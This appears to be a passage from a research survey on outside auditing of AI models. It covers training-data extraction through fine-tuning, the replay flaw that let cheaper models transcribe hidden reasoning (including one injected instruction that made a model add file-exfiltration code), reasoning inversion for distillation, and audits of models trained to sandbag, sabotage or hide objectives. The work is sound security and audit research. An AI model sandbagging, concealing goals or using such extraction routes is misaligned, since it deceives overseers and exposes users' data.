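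A researcher with full access to a model can measure how much text is memorised in its weights, whereas one who queries a closed product can measure only what gets past its safeguards. The open models in these experiments had no alignment training, so their results are weak evidence of how readily a chatbot would recite the same books.

### Fine-tuning a closed model until it recites

Fine-tuning is another way past alignment training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their providers' interfaces, along with the open DeepSeek V3.1. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into passages of novels, which a company might reasonably want a writing assistant to do. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The only text from the books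 in these prompts was phrases that happened to survive in the summaries, and the researchers excluded those from the score.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's replies covered an average of 7.4% of the words in the 81 test books, with no copied passage longer than 26 words. In one set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned each of the three models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested it on 51 books by other authors. The models' replies then covered an average of 48.5% of the words, and far more for some books.

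Coverage is a generous measure, however. It counts any match of at least five words, and it combines 100 replies to each summary. By the arithmetic above, a phrase that turns up in only 1% of replies has a 63% chance of being counted. About three-quarters of the covered words in the Murakami experiments were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in passages longer than 50 words. That works out at roughly 3% of a typical book. The table shows the books with the most text in long passages:

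| Book | Target (all closed) | Covered by matches of 5 or more words | Covered by passages of over 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |

The last column is much better evidence of memorised text, but it doesn't show that an attacker without a copy of *Coraline* could assemble two-thirds of it, because the researchers used the real book to write the summaries and to pick the matching passages out of the replies. About 40% of GPT-4o's copied passages of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt summarised, so an attacker would also have trouble putting them in order.

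The fine-tuning data can't have supplied the text, because it contained none of the test books. To find out what had made the difference, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other training material and tested the result on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's, while machine-written stories had little effect. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning a model on text it has already seen in training restores its ability to reproduce other text it memorised. This is plausible, but machine-written stories differ from Woolf's novels in many other ways, and the researchers tested the idea on only one book.

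An open model provided the clearest evidence that the memorised text was present before fine-tuning. Meta has published versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after alignment training, so the researchers could test the same books at each stage. Coverage reached 92% in the original model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the aligned version, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues could compare only two finished products, because OpenAI never released their base model.

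Liu and colleagues also argue that the models learned from complete copies of the books. They took the longest passages they had extracted and searched for them in two large collections of web text that Ai2 had used to train its OLMo models. About 90% of the passages over 150 words were missing from the collections. When the researchers ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, about 13% were missing, so most of the long passages were on the web in some form. They also found 80 of the 81 books in known pirate collections, but they describe all of this evidence as circumstantial.

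Gemini's safeguards also revealed information, because the model often returned an empty reply with a notice that named the book it had been about to recite and gave the position of the passage. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that serves the model. Google could instead identify the passages with an index of digital fingerprints, but in either case an outsider can learn from the notice that Google has had access to the book.

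The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning will protect its closed models from this attack, but other providers that offer fine-tuning have to test for it.

### What an open model adds

None of these extractions from closed models needed an open model. In the 2023 attack, people discovered the prompt and checked the results against public data. In the book experiments, a script varied the requests, and in the fine-tuning experiments, the closed GPT-4o wrote the plot summaries. Open models helped researchers choose targets and understand their results. They were essential only when they were the target, as in the work of Cooper and colleagues and the comparison of the two versions of Llama.

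An open model could still save an attacker a lot of searching, because models from different companies have memorised much of the same text. Liu and colleagues found that the three models they fine-tuned could reproduce largely the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between every pair. The models also reproduced many of the same words within each book, and the overlap between two models was 90–97% of the overlap between separate sets of results from a single model. An attacker could therefore use an open model, where exact probabilities are cheap to compute, to find memorised passages, and then pay to query the closed model only where success was likely.

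Ahmed and colleagues did this to some extent when they chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. They didn't test a comparable set of books chosen another way, so their results can't show how much the choice helped. Choosing from a bestseller list might have worked nearly as well, because Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on Goodreads and how much of it the models reproduced. The advantage of an open model is clearer when choosing which pages of a book to try.

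This works only for text that both models have learned. Providers have most reason to worry about material that nobody else has, such as licensed archives or customers' data, and an open model trained by another company can't generate passages from that material.

An open model could also write the prompts, but there is little evidence so far that this extracts more training text from closed products than a person can with a simple script. *Alpaca against Vicuna* included only a small, inconclusive test on a closed model, and LeakAgent's search for training text targeted an open model.

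### What gpt-oss suggests about OpenAI's data

An open model can also reveal something about its maker. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open models, and described their training data only in general terms. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the models' weights to look for clues about the closed GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens.

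A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training changes these rows. Finke measured the size of every row in gpt-oss. Many of the unusually large ones belonged to common English words or programming terms, but those for tokens in other scripts included a group of Chinese phrases from adult and gambling websites. Each phrase was a single token, presumably because it appeared often in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary.

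A phrase can be in the vocabulary without appearing in the text that later trained the model. A model can't learn which characters a token stands for unless the token appears in its training text, so Finke used translation to test whether the phrases had appeared there. He had GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the largest rows, four times per model. GPT-5 was right all four times for just over a third of the tokens and wrong all four times for a similar number. Claude 4, a closed model from another company, translated them all, which shows that the phrases themselves were not too obscure.

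Finke concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the phrases it recognised. This is a kind of membership test, and an unusually direct one for a closed model. But the evidence came from GPT-5's own answers, and gpt-oss only helped him decide which tokens to ask about. The vocabulary was already public, so someone with more patience could have worked through it without the gpt-oss weights.

The size of a row is also a rough guide. One reader objected that Finke's measure mixes many factors, which Finke would need controlled experiments to separate. The reader questioned, for example, the assumptions about the training procedure that Finke used to estimate how long OpenAI trained the model. The translation test avoids most of these problems, but four attempts per token is a small sample, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that a phrase was absent from the training data.

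Even a correct answer shows only that a short phrase appeared somewhere in the model's training data. Finke found that the models did better on phrases with more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with a correlation of 0.45. Some of the GitHub pages were spam. Others were lists of terms for content filters to block, so GPT-5 could have learned the name of an adult website without OpenAI training it on any page from that site.

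## Recovering hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes new reasoning for every query, so an outsider can't find that reasoning on the web or in a public collection of training text. Researchers have tried two workarounds. The first made a weaker model output the reasoning of a stronger model from the same provider. It worked until 2026, when the providers fixed the flaw it relied on. The second trains an open model to write a plausible substitute for the hidden reasoning. Because the substitute is invented, its value to an attacker depends on how much a student model can learn from it.

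### What providers send instead of the reasoning

Providers hide reasoning partly to stop competitors from training on it. The reasoning can also contain material that a model's safety training keeps out of its answers. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) asked the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal but to output only advice for carmakers. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Providers are reluctant to train such material out of the reasoning because the model might then stop writing down what it is really doing, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring it.

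Customers usually get a summary and a token count in place of the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, the median summary is about 590 tokens long, and the reasoning is typically about four times as long. Providers give the token count because customers pay for the reasoning they can't see. Outsiders can use this count to check a claimed leak, since recovered text should be about as long as the text the provider charged for.

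The third is an encrypted block containing the full reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) shows an example OpenAI reply in which the field for readable reasoning is empty and the next field holds a long string of apparently random characters. The customer's software stores this string and returns it with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider keeping a copy. The encryption also includes a check that fails if anyone alters the block.

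But the model has to read its earlier reasoning, so the provider decrypts the block before passing it to the model. The reasoning is then in the model's input, like a system prompt, and the provider relies on training and filters to stop the model from repeating it.

### The flaw in the encrypted blocks

The flaw was that providers accepted encrypted blocks outside the conversations that had produced them; nobody broke the encryption itself. Green had shown that customers could replay blocks out of order or in a different conversation, which suggested that each provider used a single key for all blocks. He reported this in May 2026 and said the providers did not acknowledge "any security implications" from such replays.

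Panfilov and colleagues tested Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July and found that a block also worked in another customer's account and, in most cases, with another model from the same provider. A provider's strongest models are trained to refuse requests for their reasoning, but its cheaper ones often have weaker safeguards. The researchers passed blocks from strong models to weaker ones and got the weaker models to transcribe them. The strong model never received a suspicious request, so a provider watching only that model would have seen nothing unusual.

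Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini Robotics 1.6, all closed models, did the decoding. An open model could not have done this, because only the provider has the key. Haiku was the easiest to use, and one fixed request worked for every block in the main test. Luna needed several different requests and repeated attempts. The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces with Haiku would cost about $720.

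Blocks from Claude Fable 5 did not work with any other Claude model the researchers tried, although Fable 5 could read blocks from all of them. Anthropic could therefore have restricted its other models' blocks in the same way, though this would have made it harder for customers to switch models mid-conversation.

### How accurate the decoded reasoning was

The researchers did not have the original reasoning to compare with the decoded text, so they compared the text's length with the number of tokens billed. They gave each model 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, decoded the resulting blocks and measured the length of the text by passing it back to the model that had produced it. In a summary published by the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of decoded to billed tokens was 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and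 89% of the traces came within 5% of the billed length. The decoded text was about five times as long as the summaries that customers normally see.

A matching length makes it unlikely that the decoder summarised the reasoning or left out large parts of it. The decoder could still have changed some words, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't verify every token. The style is also some evidence that the text was real. Decoded reasoning from GPT-5 is often a string of clipped, ungrammatical notes, whereas a model making up reasoning would probably have written more fluently.

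### Private data in published logs

Blocks worked across accounts, so anyone who found another person's block could decode it. Developers often publish complete logs of their work with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected logs of 6,708 sessions from GitHub and from Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and keys that give software access to paid services.

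Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but a session can include many blocks, and 4.9% of the sessions leaked at least one item. A language model did the labelling, so the counts may include mistakes. Much of the personal data belonged to people whom researchers had invented to test agents, but the sessions of real users still yielded 62 access keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

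Of the 704 sensitive items in real users' sessions, 64 did not appear in the readable part of the log. Developers may have removed some of them before publishing, but they could not see or edit the copies in the encrypted blocks. Requests to clean up a log repeatedly caused leaks because the model listed the secrets in its reasoning while working out what to delete.

The other 640 items are evidence that the decoding worked. If the decoder received only the block, as in the researchers' main example, it would have been very unlikely to guess a random access key that also appears in the readable log.

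An attacker could also use the flaw to influence a model by hiding an instruction in a block and putting the block in a shared session. When someone resumed the session, the model treated the instruction as its own earlier thinking. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked for a script to edit a presentation and added code that would upload the file to an attacker's server.

### What changed after the disclosure

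The researchers reported the flaw to the providers before publishing their paper in August. All of the providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working, largely because providers had tied blocks more closely to their original conversations. OpenAI later confirmed the flaw. It also said that others had tried a similar method on its models in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

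The first fixes were incomplete. Anthropic called its own "short-term mitigations" in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reported that OpenAI's August changes left a gap in a feature that shortens long conversations, and that OpenAI closed the gap on October 23. An auditor should therefore test every feature that gives a model access to earlier reasoning, including features that only store or compress it.

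The researchers studied open models mainly as possible products of distillation. When they gave Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, the first few words of Claude's decoded reasoning, the model's reasoning and visible answer became more like Claude's. In some cases, the answer was almost identical. An open DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, did not respond this way. The researchers say that the similarity "cannot causally establish distillation", and Moonshot has denied distilling another model to make Kimi K3. Kimi K3 could also have picked up Claude's style from text that other people had published.

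### Training an open model to write the missing reasoning

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a way to recover hidden reasoning without a flaw in the provider's interface. An inverter learns from a model whose reasoning is visible, then guesses the reasoning of a model that hides it. The researchers call this trace inversion, where a trace is the full text of a model's reasoning on one question. It applies the same idea as output2prompt, an earlier method that Morris and Shmatikov also worked on, which reconstructs hidden prompts from ordinary answers.

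Their closed target was GPT-5.4 mini, and open models did everything else. The process has three stages:

1. The attacker puts 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic to an open surrogate model and records its reasoning and answers. Another open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes a short summary of each trace.
2. The attacker trains an inverter, also based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reproduce the surrogate's reasoning from the question, the answer and the summary.
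3. The attacker puts 10,000 different questions to the target. The inverter writes a trace for each answer, and the attacker fine-tunes a student model on these traces together with the target's answers.

In the second stage, training minimises the average of

$$-\log p_I(t'\mid x',y',b')$$

where $x'$ is the question, $y'$ is the surrogate's answer, $b'$ is the summary, $t'$ is the surrogate's actual reasoning and $p_I$ is the probability the inverter assigns to it. In the third stage, the student minimises

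$$-\log p_S(\hat t,y\mid x)$$

where $\hat t$ is the invented reasoning and $y$ is the target's answer to question $x$. The student therefore learns to write out its working before it answers.

One published example is to find the number $k$ that makes $k\vec a+\vec b$ parallel to $\vec a-3\vec b$, where $\vec a=(1,2)$ and $\vec b=(-3,2)$. GPT-5.4 mini returned a short derivation with the answer $k=-\frac13$ and a vague summary about setting up a proportion. From these, the inverter generated a long passage that restated the problem, discussed what "same or opposite direction" means, set up the equations and checked for other solutions, with hesitations such as "Hmm" and "Wait".

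The inverter works best if its training summaries resemble the target's, so the researchers adjusted the summarising model's instructions until its output matched GPT-5.4 mini's in length and style. The summarising model's summaries had a median length of 537 tokens, compared with 592 for the real ones, and about 97% of both were in the first person. Collecting the target's 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173.

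### How close the invented reasoning is to the original

GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning is hidden, so the researchers measured accuracy on DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning is visible. A realistic test required a surrogate weaker than the target, so they used an open model with 1.5 billion weights (the "small surrogate") that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

With the small surrogate, the inverted traces were 81% as long as R1's on average, and their token F1 was 52.8 out of 100. Untrained Qwen, when asked to write the reasoning, produced traces about a sixth as long as R1's and scored 35.4. The improvement on ROUGE-L was smaller, from 17.6 to 24.8. Any two long solutions to the same mathematics problem will share many words and symbols, so these figures don't show that the inverter recovered the steps R1 took.

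For GPT-5.4 mini, the resemblance may be weaker still. The inverter writes in the chatty style of its surrogate, whereas the reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues decoded from other GPT models often looks like rough notes. An auditor who finds a fluent trace attributed to a closed model should consider whether an inverter wrote it. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have recovered GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning, and argue that an attacker who only wants a better student model doesn't need it.

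### How much the students improved

The researchers trained two open student models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each cell in the table gives a student's percentage accuracy first on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and then on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Training material | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2 / 28.3 | 42.1 / 16.6 |
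| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 / 27.6 | 13.0 / 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 / 1.6 | 16.4 / 5.5 |
| Small surrogate's own reasoning | 63.2 / 19.7 | 48.8 / 11.3 |
| Inverted traces, small surrogate | 73.2 / 31.6 | 48.3 / 16.8 |
| R1's own reasoning | 72.2 / 43.7 | 59.6 / 23.8 |
| Inverted traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0 / 43.7 | 52.4 / 19.9 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the comparison with training on answers alone. Qwen scored 68.4% on MATH500 and 27.6% on JEEBench with answers alone, and 76.0% and 43.7% with inversion using R1 as the surrogate. They report 77.6% for the same MATH500 setting in a separate test of how the number of queries affects the results. But training on answers alone had made Qwen slightly worse and Llama much worse, so part of the apparent gain comes from recovering abilities the students had before training. Compared with the original Qwen,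 the gains were 4.8 points on MATH500 and 15.4 on JEEBench.

R1 probably accounts for most of the larger gain. Its reasoning is public, and training Qwen directly on it gave the same JEEBench score without querying GPT-5.4 mini. Llama did better on both tests when trained on R1's own reasoning. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these benchmarks, so an attacker who already has R1 gains little from inverting the closed model.

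The small surrogate gives a better idea of what an attacker could gain from a target stronger than any available open model. Qwen scored 10 points higher on MATH500 and 12 higher on JEEBench when trained on inverted traces than when trained on the surrogate's own reasoning. Llama gained 5.5 points on JEEBench and lost half a point on MATH500. This supports the researchers' main claim that an inverter can turn a strong model's answers into better training material than the weak surrogate could supply alone. But the improvement over the original students was modest: 2.0 and 3.3 points for Qwen, and 6.2 and 0.2 for Llama.

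The method also did not help with programming. On LiveCodeBench, a test of code writing, Qwen scored 28.9% before training on inverted traces. After training, it scored 28.9% with R1 as the surrogate and 25.6% with the small surrogate. The researchers suspect that the traces were too close in style to mathematical reasoning.

Hiding the summaries would give providers only a little protection. With R1 as the surrogate and no summaries, Qwen still scored 71.8% on MATH500 and 41.6% on JEEBench. More queries seem to help the attacker. Qwen reached 80.8% on MATH500 with 15,000 queries, far fewer than the 114,000 examples in the public collection that supplied the questions.

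### What exact reasoning adds

If training a student model on invented reasoning worked as well as training it on the real traces, providers would gain little by hiding the real ones. Zhang and colleagues could compare the two directly by using R1 as the target. Qwen scored 71.8% on MATH500 after training on traces inverted with the small surrogate, and 72.2% after training on R1's real traces. On JEEBench, the real traces gave a clearly better score, 43.7% compared with 36.3%. For Llama, the real traces gave a score 9.4 points higher on MATH500 but slightly lower on JEEBench.

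When the researchers trained the inverter on R1's own reasoning, a student model trained on the inverter's traces sometimes did better than one trained on R1's real traces. They think this is because real reasoning includes dead ends, while an inverter that is given the answer produces a more direct path to it. This isn't a realistic attack, because anyone with R1's reasoning could use it directly, but it suggests that a small student may learn more from tidied-up reasoning.

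OpenAI tested the value of exact reasoning on its own models. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes how the company trained two copies of one student model on the work of a much stronger teacher. One copy learned from what users normally see, including answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, while the other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. The tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the students would also become better at attacking software.

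The results depended on how much the students could write during each test. The table shows the percentage scores reported in the Japanese article 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) for the largest limit, about 520,000 tokens. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test. The further training was a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the students for correct results.

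| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After further training | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After further training | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, however, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench after further training, scoring 18.0% compared with 13.6% for the student trained on exact reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student trained on exact reasoning kept its lead after further training only at the largest limit tested. An agency report, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, describes the advantage more loosely as lasting at "higher inference budgets".

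OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. The advantage at the largest limit supports this, since a determined attacker would pay for long runs. But the study was internal and tested only one student model, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning secret. OpenAI says it will repeat the work with other student models and training methods.

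The choice of comparison may also make exact reasoning look more valuable than it is. An attacker who has only summaries can run them through an inverter and train on the reasoning it generates, rather than on the bare summaries, which made Qwen far worse in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI's published comparison leaves out this option, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would lose by using generated reasoning instead of the exact reasoning.

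The usual way of scoring students may also miss some of what they have learned. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares distillation with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did more to improve a model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, while distillation more efficiently extended what the paper calls the reasoning boundary, which is how complex a problem the model can solve given many attempts.

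The paper's explanation is that distillation penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so the student learns all of the teacher's approaches, including the ones the teacher rarely uses. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens whichever approaches already earn rewards, and the model may abandon the rest.

Suppose a test has two problems. A student trained with reinforcement learning solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. A student trained by distillation solves the first 50% of the time and the second 10% of the time. On a single attempt, the reinforcement-learning student has the better average, 45% compared with 30%. With 30 attempts at each problem, it can still solve only the first, while the distilled student is almost certain to solve the first and has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of solving the second. The distilled student is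 also the better starting point for more training, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one.

A provider that judges its defences by a student's first attempts may therefore underestimate what an attacker has gained. The paper recommends testing students at their reasoning boundary, which indicates how good they could become after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's result at the largest limit may reflect the same effect, although OpenAI varied how much the student could write rather than how many attempts it had. Zhang and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning, so their scores don't show whether invented reasoning would give an attacker as good a starting point for reinforcement learning as real reasoning would.

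## Finding behaviour the provider did not disclose

A hidden behaviour is something a model does, or would do in certain circumstances, that neither its documentation nor ordinary use reveals. It may be an objective the model acquired in training, a trigger that changes what it does, or a consistent tendency too slight for users to notice. Sometimes the provider doesn't know about it either. Unlike an extracted system prompt, memorised passage or reasoning trace, a hidden behaviour has no original text that a finding could later be checked against.

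In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have 14 such behaviours. One model flatters every user. Another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and treats everyone else normally.

### Why behaviour is harder to find than text

The search loop that extracts text needs a score for each reply, and auditors can't score replies for a behaviour they haven't thought of. A model that flatters users in almost every conversation is easy to catch, but one that favours Anthropic's staff will seem normal until an auditor happens to claim to work there.

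An auditor can also see evidence of a behaviour and fail to recognise it. Another AuditBench model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The software agent auditing it had summaries describing this change, but mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one.

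Providers write down some of the behaviour they intend, and outsiders can try to extract that text, as with the document about Claude's character covered in a later section. But there is no such text to extract for tendencies that arose by accident.

### Training an open model to find revealing prompts

An investigator model works backwards from a behaviour to a prompt that produces it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained the open Llama 3.1 8B to do this, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main target too. They treat the task as sampling a prompt $x$ given a response $y$:

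$$p(x\mid y)\propto p_m(y\mid x)\,p_m(x)$$

$p_m(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_m(x)$ is the probability of the prompt, which is higher for natural text. Suppose one prompt draws the response 90% of the time, while another draws it only 1% of the time but is a million times as likely to occur. The formula gives the second prompt about 11,000 times as much weight as the first. This suits an auditor, who mostly wants to know what ordinary users might run into.

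The training has three stages:

1. The researchers collect ordinary prompts, record the target's replies and train the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each wanted response. Further training teaches it to prefer whichever prompts make the response more probable.
3. The researchers repeat the second stage several times, each time penalising prompts like those from earlier rounds. They call this Frank-Wolfe iteration, after an older optimisation method.

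The third stage exists because the second tends to use a single strategy repeatedly, such as asking the target to repeat the wanted words. In a test on ordinary web text, the second stage cut a measure of the prompts' variety from 0.897 to 0.400. Combining the investigators from every round raised it to 1.432.

To search for a behaviour, the auditor describes it instead of supplying an exact response. One model writes a reply that fits the description, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that leads to that reply. Li and colleagues tried this with 3,600 false answers to common questions and 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behaviour from a psychiatric manual. The full method got the target to support 85% of the false answers and show 81% of the abnormal behaviours.

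These rates are less impressive than they look. An attempt counted as a success if any of 25 prompts worked, and the judge was the same model as the target. The first stage alone reached 82% and 76%, so the later training added little. Some successes also show only that the target will role-play, not that it believes the claim it supports. For example, to get it to support the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote as someone who had just been bitten, and the target continued the story.

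All these behaviour tests targeted open models. The researchers also tried prompts developed on Llama against the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only in separate tests of safeguards, and the prompts worked far less often on them than on Llama.

Training an investigator directly against a closed model would be difficult because the method needs the probability the model assigns to a response the auditor chooses, which closed interfaces rarely provide. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler version that scored only the target's written replies. This would suit a closed model better, but it did significantly worse. Both versions can only test for a behaviour that someone has already named.

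### Blind audits

To test whether auditors can form the right suspicion on their own, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring used during training and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams discovered this objective.

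Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay of this game with AI agents in place of the human teams. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used the game while developing the agents, so the agents may do less well on a new case.

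In the replay, the agents could chat with the model, inspect its internal states and search its training data. Anthropic reports that the last two were key to winning. In one run, an agent examined the model's internal states, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with it. A customer of a closed product could have confirmed the guess the same way, but would not have had access to the internal states that prompted it. The agents sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, so these results are only indirect evidence of what human auditors need.

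Marks and colleagues' game had no models without hidden behaviour, so it couldn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models as controls. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two, both built on the open Llama 3.3 70B, sandbagged, meaning that they hid an ability during a test. They scored worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were the controls, which did not sandbag but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

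A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers and could inspect the models' internal states, which is more access than any customer of a closed product has. It still classified only one of the five models correctly, mistaking all three normal models for sandbaggers and missing one of the two real ones. Much of the failure came from relying on the models' written answers. The distracting habits made normal models look suspicious, and the sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a truly weaker model, so their answers contained little evidence of sandbagging.

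With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, the team got two of five right, still worse than guessing. Retraining on a single worked example from the test was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too. An outsider could in principle try the same retraining through a provider's fine-tuning interface.

Auditors do much better when the model doesn't conceal its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared the two models that weren't saboteurs.

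### Petri and the audit of finished products

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for automated audits, in October 2025. An auditor model turns a short description of a scenario into a conversation with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that running 111 descriptions on 14 leading models produced examples of deception, resistance to oversight and cooperation with misuse.

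Petri needs only queries, so researchers can use it on closed products. But nobody has a complete list of a real product's hidden behaviours, so these results can't show what share of those behaviours Petri found. The scenarios also limit the search to problems someone has already imagined.

A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. An add-on called Dish, which Anthropic describes as far more realistic, can run the tests with the target model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model. Outsiders usually have neither, although they could use a published or extracted system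 prompt.

### Detection rates in AuditBench

The hidden behaviours in AuditBench are known, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained them into the models. The 56 main targets are versions of the open Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Each model learned its behaviour either from conversations that demonstrated it or from invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to the behaviour. This was necessary because the models taught from documents had confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training, according to their earlier summary.

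The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows success rates averaged over all targets.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Batches of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
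| Batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies with an opening chosen for the target | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 to write up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques worked no better than chat. The agent often didn't do so, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, it never used that option.

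Generated user messages helped expose the model that favours Anthropic's staff. When the researchers' tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced people who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such people. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies and discovered the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. It rarely did so when it only chatted with the model.

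Sheshadri and colleagues class these tools as "black-box" because they don't use the weights, but the tools require the auditor to bypass the chat format or write the start of the model's reply, which many closed products don't allow. The chat-only rate of 35.5% is therefore a better guide to what this agent could do as an ordinary customer. The researchers didn't try giving the agent large batches of ordinary chat prompts, which a customer could also send.

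The average also hides large differences between targets. On models taught from demonstrations and given the stronger training against confession, the success rate averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of target real closed models most resemble.

Access to the weights did not guarantee better results. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal states to push its behaviour in some direction, and steering towards honesty hindered the audit. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. An auditor should test any fault a model reports before accepting it, especially if the report was obtained by pressure.

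Sheshadri and colleagues also found one behaviour they hadn't planted. A language model's review of 11,060 transcripts of the investigations showed that some targets continued past the end of their replies and wrote the user's next message. The researchers needed the training data to find the cause, a mistake in about 11% of the examples used in one kind of training. They corrected the mistake and repeated the experiments.

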